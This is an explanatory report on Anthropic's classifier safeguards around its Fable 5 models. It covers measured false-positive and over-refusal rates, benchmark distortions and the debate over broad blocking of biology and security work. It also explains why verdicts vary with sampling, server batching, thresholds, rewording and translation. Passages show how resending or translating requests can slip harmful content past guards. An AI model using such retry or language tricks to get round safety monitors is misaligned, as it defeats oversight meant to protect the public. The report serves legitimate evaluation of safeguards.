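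The biology update followed on August 7. Anthropic measured a drop of about 85 percent in the biology requests that the system rerouted to a weaker model. The update mostly helped people asking everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

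With Fable 5.1 in September, the company widened the cybersecurity margin again because the model had become more capable. It also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A more accurate classifier can make fewer unintended blocks even if its designers set it to block more on purpose. Fable 5.1 also allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did.

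The rules for Fable 5.2 are similar. Anthropic's current help page says the model can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks, but users should expect high fallback rates. A large fraction of dual-use biology requests still goes to Opus 5, as does a narrow set of frontier model development tasks. The page lists biology, distillation and frontier model development as having the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. This implies a higher rate for cybersecurity, but the page gives no figures.

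*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 sends cybersecurity requests to an older model less often than Fable 5 does. As the Opus models have become more capable, their classifiers have covered more topics. Opus 5.5 also reroutes some biology questions, which Opus 5 does not, so a toxicologist who moves to the newer model may see more blocks.

### Under 5 percent of sessions or 0.05 percent of queries

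Anthropic's launch figure was under 5 percent of sessions. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* (2026), which retells a Fast Company article, gives a much smaller figure, saying that the fallback affects about 0.05 percent of queries.

The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because one counts blocked queries and the other counts sessions with at least one block. If each query had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being blocked, a session would need about 103 queries to reach a 5 percent chance of at least one block. A session of 20 queries would have about a 1 percent chance, which also fits the figure of less than 5 percent.

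The smaller figure, 0.05 percent, probably describes the safeguard on frontier model development, although Developments Today applies it to all the fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This was the only Fable 5 safeguard that Anthropic had hidden, and the company first estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The article quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard must be broader than a hidden one, so a rise to 0.05 percent would make sense after Anthropic made this one visible. The session figure comes directly from Anthropic's announcement and is the safer one to cite for Fable 5's classifiers as a whole at launch.

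Small rates add up in long jobs. An AI agent working on a software project may send hundreds of requests to the model in an afternoon, and the classifiers check each one. At 0.05 percent per check, the chance of at least one block in 200 independent checks is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent

Blocks cluster within conversations because each request repeats much of the text before it, so the checks aren't independent. Across 1,000 sessions with 200 checks each, a flag rate of 0.05 percent gives 100 blocks. If these fall at random, they affect about 95 sessions. If they come ten to a session, they affect only 10, but the product may be close to useless for those 10 users.

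This clustering can be strong. Anthropic originally expected its safeguard on frontier model development to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to the passage Claburn quotes. If those organisations sent 0.1 percent of all traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30 percent of their requests. They may well send more, which would lower the share, but they could still learn very little from the 0.03 percent figure about how often their own requests would be affected.

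### What outside testers measured

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that compares models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. About 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, went to Opus 4.8, and most of those were science questions. The share was 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, and 2 percent on the company's test of real-world office work.

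*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares several other evaluations. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The Agents' Last Exam team, which tests models on long tasks with checkable outcomes, reported refusals on about 35 percent of them. A chart in the article shows a fallback rate of 100 percent on the programming benchmark ProgramBench.

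*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from around the time of the launch, used plainly harmless questions: the first 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question was sent to Fable 5 in a separate run of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120. Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions, so the tool and the wording of the prompts did not cause the blocks.

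The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The author emphasizes that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but with only 15 questions in each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. There is much stronger evidence that the classifier blocked most elementary biology, which fits Anthropic's statement that it launched with nearly all biology blocked.

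The MMLU result for computer security looks odd beside Vals AI's rate of nearly 100 percent on cybersecurity. The MMLU questions cover concepts. If Vals AI's questions involved working with code or attacks, the classifier may be reacting to practical tasks rather than textbook knowledge. This is also the first guess in the MMLU study.

| Measurement | Unit | Share blocked or sent to another model |
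|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 at launch | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, office work | Tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis, whole index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, as reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Tasks | About 35% |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions | 36% |
| Artificial Analysis, whole index, Fable 5.1 in September | Output tokens | About 4% |

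The last row gives the share of output tokens written by a fallback model, and a rerouted task may need much more or much less text than an average one. The two numbers also describe different models, so we can't conclude from them that the rate has halved since June. Neither number estimates the rate that ordinary users encounter, because benchmarks contain far more graduate-level science than everyday conversations do.

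### Scoring the model or the product

Evaluators also had to decide what a score for Fable 5 should measure. They could try to measure the model alone, using only the tasks it answered itself, or measure the product, including blocks and any answers from Opus 4.8. Developers who use the API without a fallback get a third result, because they get no answer when a question is blocked.

Vals AI published two of these scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, but it scored 55.56 percent and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap of almost 38 points comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the test.

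Yet the same change lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. A developer who looked at the overall score would conclude that the blocks hardly mattered, but a chemistry tutor built on the API would fail on a large part of its work.

A wrongful block can do little harm when a good substitute is available. Opus 4.8 could answer most of the blocked GPQA questions, so someone using Claude's own apps might have lost little. Results were less reassuring on the longer tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed by itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The composite pass rate was 22.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

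The diverted tasks were not a random selection and could have been harder, which may explain some of that difference. The figures also seem inconsistent. If the composite is a simple average over all tasks, these pass rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of tasks, so the reported 35 percent may count something else.

The clearest evidence that classifiers can make a model less useful comes from a test run before and after a change to them. The company Mercor tested Fable 5 on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, in June and again after the model's return in July. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* (2026), the score fell by roughly ten points to 54.8 percent. Almost all of the loss was in the half called Observability, where the model diagnoses faults from data that running software produces, and its score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. In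 the other half, which involves connecting software systems, the score fell by only two points.

Mercor attributes the drop to the new cybersecurity classifier. This fits with Anthropic's prediction of more wrongful blocks in debugging, and with scores on Mercor's test of professional office tasks, which barely moved (43.6 percent before, 43.3 percent after). But Mercor does not report how many requests were rerouted to Opus 4.8. The drop is about half the gap between Fable 5's original score and Opus 4.8's 45.3 percent. If rerouting explains all of it, either the classifier must have affected a large share of the tasks, or switching models partway through a task lowers the score more than Opus 4.8's overall score would suggest.

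No single score is enough to judge the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* observes that a test without classifiers measures a system the public cannot use. A test with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a threshold. The most useful reports give the score with fallback, the score with blocks counted as failures, the test date, and the share of tasks the classifiers stopped.

### The dispute over the broad launch

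Anthropic defends the broad biology classifier by saying that a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months, and that most people who wanted the model had no interest in biology. Those people got it in June, while biologists' questions went to a weaker model that they already had.

The other half of the defence is the size of the possible harm. The company was no longer sure that its older, narrow weapons classifiers were enough, because newer models could do real research. In one test, Mythos 5 and its predecessor predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than specialised protein models without any specific training for the task. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A request for this kind of help need not mention a weapon,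 so a narrow filter could easily miss it.

The risk assessment behind this is uncertain. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the same model without the biology safeguards, did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts. It rated the overall risk of catastrophe from such weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model. In the formula above, the company was relying on a very large M and a small p, and outsiders can't check either value.

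In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz defends the classifiers with an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. He thinks critics should compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 instead of the unrestricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic was never going to release to everyone. He argues that users are better off if the classifiers send them back to Opus 4.8 in 5 percent of cases than if they have to use it all the time. He also calls the safeguards overeager and wants the rate to fall to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent.

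An average of 5 percent mattered little to the researchers who complained. Safety margins most affect people whose legitimate work is closest to the danger, and these people are often working to prevent it. Famulare models epidemics, and Lee trains and advises people who defend computer networks. Such users may be blocked in nearly every session, on the subjects where a stronger model would help them most. Programmes for verified users can ease this problem, but at launch the biology programme was still only planned, and it was to begin with a small number of researchers.

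Some critics also rejected the idea that restricting access makes the world safer. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the classifier for frontier model development would leave people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease with worse help on the AI part of their research. Goldman quotes his view that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". Anthropic says this classifier is narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. If it is as precise as the company intends, most of the medical work Neyshabur had in mind would also be unaffected.

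The complaint about elementary questions is harder to answer. No plausible estimate of the damage from a biological attack justifies blocking "What is protein?", because the answer would not help an attacker. The classifier blocked such questions because it could not yet distinguish textbook biology from research. The August retraining removed most of these blocks, so the problem was solvable, and Anthropic can only reply that it chose not to wait for the solution. That position is reasonable if a company tells its customers plainly what it has blocked. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, said publicly that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

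The catastrophe argument applies less well to the July cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company described the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. It still blocked that behaviour, working closely with the government that had imposed the export controls, and accepted that more ordinary debugging would be wrongly blocked.

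## Why can the same request be blocked once and answered the next time?

When the same request is blocked once and answered the next time, the model may have written a different answer, which gave the classifier different text to score. The classifier may also have scored the same text slightly differently, because the arithmetic varies with how busy the server is. A tiny difference can reverse the decision if the score is close to the threshold. Or the company may have changed the classifier, or its assessment of the user's account, between the two tries.

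Researchers have measured the variation in answers and in arithmetic, but mostly on open models and on classifiers unrelated to safety. The classifiers around Claude and ChatGPT work in similar ways, so they should vary for the same reasons, but this is an inference from their design.

Two requests are identical only if the classifier receives the same text both times. In an app with stored memory or web search, the user may type the same words, but the memory or search results added to the request may have changed. Repeating a single API request with no history makes a cleaner comparison.

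### The model writes a different answer

To write each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Two answers to the same question therefore usually differ in wording, and sometimes in content.

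Suppose a student asks why death cap mushrooms damage the liver. The model might describe the symptoms and treatment in one answer, and also explain how chemists isolate the toxin in another. An output or exchange classifier would probably give the second answer a higher risk score, so it could block only that one. An input classifier reads only the question, so differences between answers can't explain why it blocks the question once and allows it the next time.

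The best evidence on how much answers vary comes from model refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026, first published 2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that determine the model's random choices) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

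Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one label across the 20 settings. When only the seed changed, the range was 13 to 24 percent at temperature 1 and 5 to 12 percent at temperature 0.

The share of unstable prompts varied by topic. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that measure, 89 percent of requests involving copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that models give less consistent answers when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all.

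Some of the label changes came from the judge rather than the models. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model had given five identical answers at temperature 0, so any change of label had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge. The true number may be higher, because this check could not cover prompts whose answers differed at all.

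Using three labels also inflates the figures. The average rate across all four models fell from 24.9 percent to 17.8 percent when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted it as refusal.

Larsen measured refusals by small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, not classifier blocks, so these percentages can't tell us how often Claude's blocks come and go. They do suggest one way the same request could be blocked only some of the time. An output classifier is unlikely to block a refusal but may well block a compliant answer, so if the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, the block may appear only when it complies. This matters less for a harmless question, which the model would answer every time. In that case, the variation has to come from how much technical detail each answer includes.

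A guard model that writes out its reasoning can add more randomness, because the software may sample that reasoning too. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) had an open guard model reason about the same material again, and its verdict changed in 2.5 percent of the text cases and 7.8 percent of the image cases. OpenAI's reasoning monitor could vary in the same way, but nobody outside the company can check.

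Removing the reasoning may not make verdicts more consistent. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared repeated runs of 70 prompts on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and service changed at least one label between runs. Eight of them let the researchers turn reasoning down to its lowest setting, and in seven of those eight, the number of prompts with inconsistent labels then rose. The study was not about safety, but it suggests that reasoning can make a verdict more consistent even when the wording of the reasoning changes from run to run.

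### The arithmetic changes with server load

Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers for only 17.6 percent of prompts at temperature 0, a setting that removes random choices and should make a model give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes the variation to the arithmetic on the graphics chips that run the models. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains how this happens.

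A computer stores most numbers with a limited count of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. The same thing happens with each remaining 4, and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 from one pair and 8 from the other. Their sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. (The exact total is 1,012.)

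A language model adds up very long lists of numbers for every token it processes. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides the work among the processor's cores. A large batch has enough work for each core to add up whole lists. In a small batch some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split one list among several cores and combine their partial sums. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

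A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever the size of the batch. The standard software for running language models isn't batch-invariant. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't see or control. Two identical requests can produce slightly different numbers if one arrives at a busy time and the other at a quiet one.

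Thinking Machines Lab showed that results vary mainly because the batch changes, and with it the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish. But the order of the additions is fixed for a given batch, and the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

To see how much this matters, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a token, the model continues each from its own text, so they can diverge further.

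The engineers then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions. All 1,000 answers were then identical.

The fix slows the server down. In a small test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the better of the company's two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version built for SGLang, an open program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the new mode produced only one per test. The new mode was still about 34 percent slower on average, and its developers recommend it mainly for debugging and for work that has to be reproducible. A company with millions of users would need a good reason to accept that slowdown all the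 time.

Batch size should affect safety classifiers in the same way. A guard model is a language model, so it uses the same operations and its score can shift with the batch. An activation probe does very little arithmetic itself, but its input is the protected model's activations, so if the batch size alters those slightly, it also alters the probe's logit. The batch can also affect an output classifier indirectly, by changing the answer it classifies.

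Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this on text classifiers in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained 180 classifiers for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, then ran the same text through each one under different conditions. The scores matched exactly when nothing changed. At full precision, changing only the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In bf16, a common format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the largest shift in a predicted probability from changing the batch size was 56.7 percentage points.

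That was the most extreme case, and most shifts were tiny. In the largest classifiers, predictions that kept their label shifted by about 0.02 percentage points on average, although this average mixes several number formats. A company that ran its guard model at full precision would see almost no batch effect.

The type of machine can also affect the verdict. Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor with a more compact number format. This changed about 0.3 percent of labels for classifiers with a dedicated scoring layer and about 2 percent for those that predict the label as a token. The input classifier in Anthropic's first system also predicted its label as a token. If a company runs one classifier on several kinds of hardware, the verdict on a borderline request could depend on which machine receives it.

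Batching alone appears to have little effect on model refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts through three small open models at different batch sizes. An automatic scorer flagged 63 apparent changes in the results. Kadadekar read them and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, or about 0.16 percent of the full test. Kadadekar then ran 55 suspect cases on both standard and batch-invariant software. The label changed in 22 cases on the standard software and in none on the batch-invariant software.

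### A score near the threshold

A shift in the score changes the verdict only if it moves the score across the threshold. If rounding can move a score by at most 0.01 and the threshold is 0.8, only requests that score between 0.79 and 0.81 can get opposite verdicts. Kasa and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. In their measurements, changing the number format or hardware did not alter any label in 3.65 million comparisons where one label was far ahead of the others.

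Near the threshold, a very small change in one classifier's output can reverse the decision. In the earlier example from Anthropic's research system, the assumed blocking threshold was 0 and the probe's logit was 1.0. If the text classifier's logit is −1.22, the final score is 0.001 and the exchange is blocked. If it is −1.23, the final score is −0.0035 and the exchange passes. Taken alone, both text-classifier logits correspond to a probability of harm of about 23 percent.

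A cascade can also reverse its verdict at the escalation threshold, even when the final score is not close to the blocking threshold. Suppose the system escalates any exchange with a probe logit above −1. At −1.01 the exchange passes and no other classifier examines it. At −0.99 it goes to the text classifier. If that classifier gives a logit of 3, the final score is about 0.81, well above the blocking threshold of 0. The user would get an answer on one try and a block on the next, although the probe's score had barely changed. Anthropic can make such cases rare by setting the escalation threshold low enough that the text classifier would also score exchanges near it as harmless.

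Borderline requests make up a tiny share of all traffic but can be a noticeable share of blocks. In the earlier example, an engineer sorts 10,000 conversations by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest. If only the tenth and eleventh are close enough to cross it, 0.02 percent of the traffic is unstable, but one of the ten blocked conversations might have passed on another try. A company that looks at its total flag rate would hardly notice, because when one conversation drops below the threshold, another may rise above it.

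One remedy is to identify borderline cases and score them again under fixed conditions. Kasa and colleagues tried this with small-margin predictions and caught all 44 label changes in a held-out test while recomputing 22 percent of the requests. Applied to a safety classifier, this would make the verdict repeatable, but it could still be wrong, since a harmless request that scores just above the threshold would be blocked every time.

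### The company changes something between the two tries

Sampling and rounding can reverse a verdict within seconds. Over days or weeks, the classifier may change. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says that the company keeps fine-tuning its classifiers to reduce false positives and also considers "a range of account trust signals". The page doesn't list those signals. The same request could therefore get a different verdict if it comes from another account, or from the same account after the company's view of it has changed.

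Anthropic announced its largest changes, such as the August retraining of the biology classifier. It probably also makes smaller changes without announcing them, since fine-tuning is continuous, but there is no public confirmation of this. When Fable 5 rerouted "What is protein?" and later answered it, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had adjusted the classifier in between or the question was a borderline case that went the other way on the next try.

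Other companies' classifiers have changed in ways that outsiders could detect. Researchers have used Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, to compare language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old model outputs with the API in April 2023. The texts were the same, but the new scores changed the models' ranking.

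In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested moderation systems twice, about six months apart. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 16.0 percent of harmless requests in the first test and 20.3 percent in the second, most likely because its vendor had updated it. The share of harmful requests caught by GPT-5.2, instructed to act as a moderator, fell by 4.3 percentage points, and they could not find out why. They conclude that the software behind a model name can change without the name changing.

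An update can change verdicts even if the company doesn't retrain the classifier. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. New releases came out almost every day during the study. Between two consecutive releases, the vendor kept the same model and changed only the software that prepares its input and presents its output. Tuzhykov sent the same 443 requests to both. Under the newer release, 18 harmful messages gained a flag and 2 lost one. Between two runs on a single release, 2 of those messages gained a flag and 4 lost one.

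This service reports an exact release label. Customers who record it with each decision can check whether a changed verdict followed an update, but those who don't can't tell an update from a random change.

### How often two tries disagree

Suppose a request has a probability p of being blocked each time someone sends it, and the tries are independent. The chance of a block followed by an answer is p(1 − p), and the chance of an answer followed by a block is (1 − p)p. The two tries therefore disagree with probability:

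2p(1 − p)

If a request has probability p of being blocked on each try, and the tries are independent, two tries will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42 percent at p = 0.3 and about 2 percent at p = 0.01. It is highest at p = 0.5, where two tries disagree half the time.

| Chance of a block on each try | Two tries disagree | A retry after a block gets an answer | Twenty tries don't all agree |
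|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99% | 18% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 88% |
| 30% | 42% | 70% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% | 88% |
| 99% | 2% | 1% | 18% |

The last column matters when comparing studies, because the share of unstable prompts grows with the number of tries. If every prompt in Larsen's test had a 1 percent chance of an unusual answer on each try, about 18 percent of prompts would change label at least once in 20 tries, but two tries would disagree only 2 percent of the time. In fact, many of Larsen's prompts never changed label and some changed often. Still, a rate of 18 to 28 percent over 20 settings doesn't mean that a user who tries twice will see a change that often.

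Anthropic tells developers that sending a blocked request to the same model again "usually earns another refusal", but gives no figure. This could be true even if the outcomes for some requests vary a good deal, because most blocks fall on requests that are very likely to be blocked each time they are sent.

For example, suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 10 have a 90 percent chance of being blocked, 20 have a 10 percent chance, and the rest have no chance. On average, the system blocks 11 requests, nine from the first group and two from the second. If users resend those 11 unchanged, the system blocks about 8.3 of them again. About three quarters of the retries fail, as Anthropic's advice would lead a developer to expect, but nearly three of the 11 get an answer.

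An answer on the second try may also come from a different model. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, the API stores which model took over a conversation for about an hour and can send later requests directly to that model. The developer can check the model name in the response before concluding that the classifier changed its decision.

The formula assumes that each try is independent, which is only roughly true. Two requests sent seconds apart may run under similar server load, so rounding could push both scores in the same direction. A change to the classifier alters p, so earlier results become a poor guide to the next one.

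This variation also helps attackers, who can keep trying. If a classifier blocks a harmful request 90 percent of the time, an attacker who sends it ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer through. Larsen found a similar weakness in the models' own refusals. Among prompts that ever got full compliance, an attacker would typically need about two tries to get it. A company therefore has a security reason to make its verdicts repeatable, besides sparing users the annoyance.

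### Tests of deployed classifiers

No known published test resends identical requests to Claude and counts how often its classifiers block a request on one attempt but not on another, though one may exist. In the closest known test, Waibl and colleagues ran most of their moderation systems five times on the same 1,400 requests. One of these systems was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they asked to judge whether each request was harmful. Anthropic's classifiers stopped it on an average of 54 requests per run, and the researchers counted each stop as a "harmful" verdict.

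The totals varied little between runs. For every system run five times, the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. OpenAI's moderation service caught about 74 percent of harmful requests, with a margin of 0.1 points between runs. But Waibl and colleagues don't report how many requests changed verdict, or whether Anthropic's classifiers stopped the same 54 each time.

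A classifier's overall catch rate can stay nearly the same while many of its decisions on individual messages change. Tuzhykov sent 2,332 messages through the same release of Tuteliq Detect three times in one day. The service caught 90.2 percent of harmful messages in the second run and 90.5 percent in the third, but between those runs 22 harmful messages gained a flag and 18 lost one. Decisions on five harmless messages changed as well. Across all three runs, 74 messages, or 3.2 percent, got a different decision at least once.

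This measurement comes from a deployed safety classifier, but it covers only one product, which screens messages between people rather than requests to a language model. A firm that the vendor had engaged paid for the study, although the vendor had no editorial control. Language models wrote all the test messages. About half were harmful, and most of the harmless ones were written to resemble harmful ones, so far more of the messages probably scored near the threshold than ordinary messages would. The share of decisions that change should therefore be well below 3.2 percent on everyday traffic, though it could be higher among the requests that a classifier blocks.

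## Why do small changes in wording, language or context change the verdict?

Two messages with the same meaning can get different scores, so one may fall below the threshold and the other above it. The text around a message can shift the score too.

Researchers measure this sensitivity with a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when they alter the input without changing its meaning. If a guard model changes its verdict on 50 of 1,000 messages after researchers reword them, the flip rate is 5 percent.

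Some of those 50 verdicts might have changed anyway, since even identical runs can disagree. A careful test therefore includes a placebo, a change with no meaning at all, such as an extra space. If the placebo alone changes 40 verdicts in 1,000, the rewording accounts for only about one percentage point:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate after the placebo

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a guard. Making the user's requests terser changed 12.9 percent of its verdicts, only slightly more than the 12.7 percent that changed when they added a space at the end and removed double spaces.

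### Rewording the text being judged

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each guard gave a language model's response a safety score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counted as unsafe. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the second score.

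In the main test, a small language model wrote several paraphrases of each response, and the researchers counted a flip if any paraphrase changed the verdict. Among ambiguous responses, with original scores between 0.25 and 0.75, the flip rate ranged from 24 to 83 percent depending on the guard. It was 36 to 75 percent among responses originally scored as clearly unsafe, and below 1 percent for every guard among those scored as clearly safe.

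Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be more consistent. For each set of paraphrases they computed one target score, and the training penalised the average distance between the guard's scores p₁ to pₙ and that target t:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

This needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. When the target was the mean, the scores drifted upward and accuracy fell. A guard that labels everything safe never changes its verdict, so a low flip rate alone doesn't show that a guard works well.

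Their preferred target depends on how the paraphrases' scores are spread. It is the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few score much less safe, and the 40th if the spread is roughly even. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.95, where higher means safer. The last score raises the mean to 0.46, while the 25th percentile is 0.32, close to the main group.

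With this target, the flip rate fell by 45 to 81 percent, depending on the guard. For the larger Llama Guard 3, it fell from 44.5 to 24.7 percent. These two rates are averages that weight the safe, ambiguous and unsafe groups equally, so they are far higher than the rate for safe responses. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five guards and barely changed for the sixth.

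The gains carried over only partly to styles missing from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For responses that a guard had scored as clearly safe, the table shows how often it scored at least one paraphrase as unsafe.

| Guard model | Ordinary paraphrases, before training | Unfamiliar styles, before training | Unfamiliar styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.3% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
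| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.8% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.1% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 0.8% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.6% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 0.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Three of the six guards became less consistent on these texts after the training. The figure of under 1 percent therefore applies to mild rewording, but an unusual style can make a guard flag a harmless text much more often.

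The study has no control condition, and some of its paraphrases probably changed the meaning. One published paraphrase pair is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second lets authorised people in. The same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and checked them. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A very strict confidence filter raised this to 92 percent but discarded most of the pairs that were close in meaning.

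### Rewording or translating a request to an agent

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested agent guards. An AI agent works through a task by making tool calls, such as reading a mailbox or sending a payment, and the guard decides before each call whether to allow it. Their test has 1,220 proposed calls, which come from 58 user instructions. They changed only the instruction and kept the agent's earlier work and the proposed call the same.

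They made six English versions of each instruction, including one with typos and one reworded by a person, and translated the instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Nineteen guards then judged the steps, though a few did not complete every condition.

English rewording had little effect. Averaged over the six versions, no general-purpose guard changed more than 1.4 percent of its verdicts beyond its placebo rate. Translation had more, especially on the four guards that their developers had built specifically to judge agents. This table gives the average excess flip rate in percentage points:

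| Guards | English rewording | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger open models | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| General models under 13 billion parameters | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Purpose-built agent guards | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The purpose-built guards were the least stable, possibly because developers had trained and tested them mainly on English material. One of them, ShieldAgent, changed 12.1 percent of its verdicts on the Swahili requests, compared with 1.6 percent for the placebo. Several mid-sized open models usually made more wrongful blocks when the language changed. The share of harmless steps blocked by Nemotron 3.5, which has 30 billion parameters, rose by 5 percentage points when the request was in Amharic.

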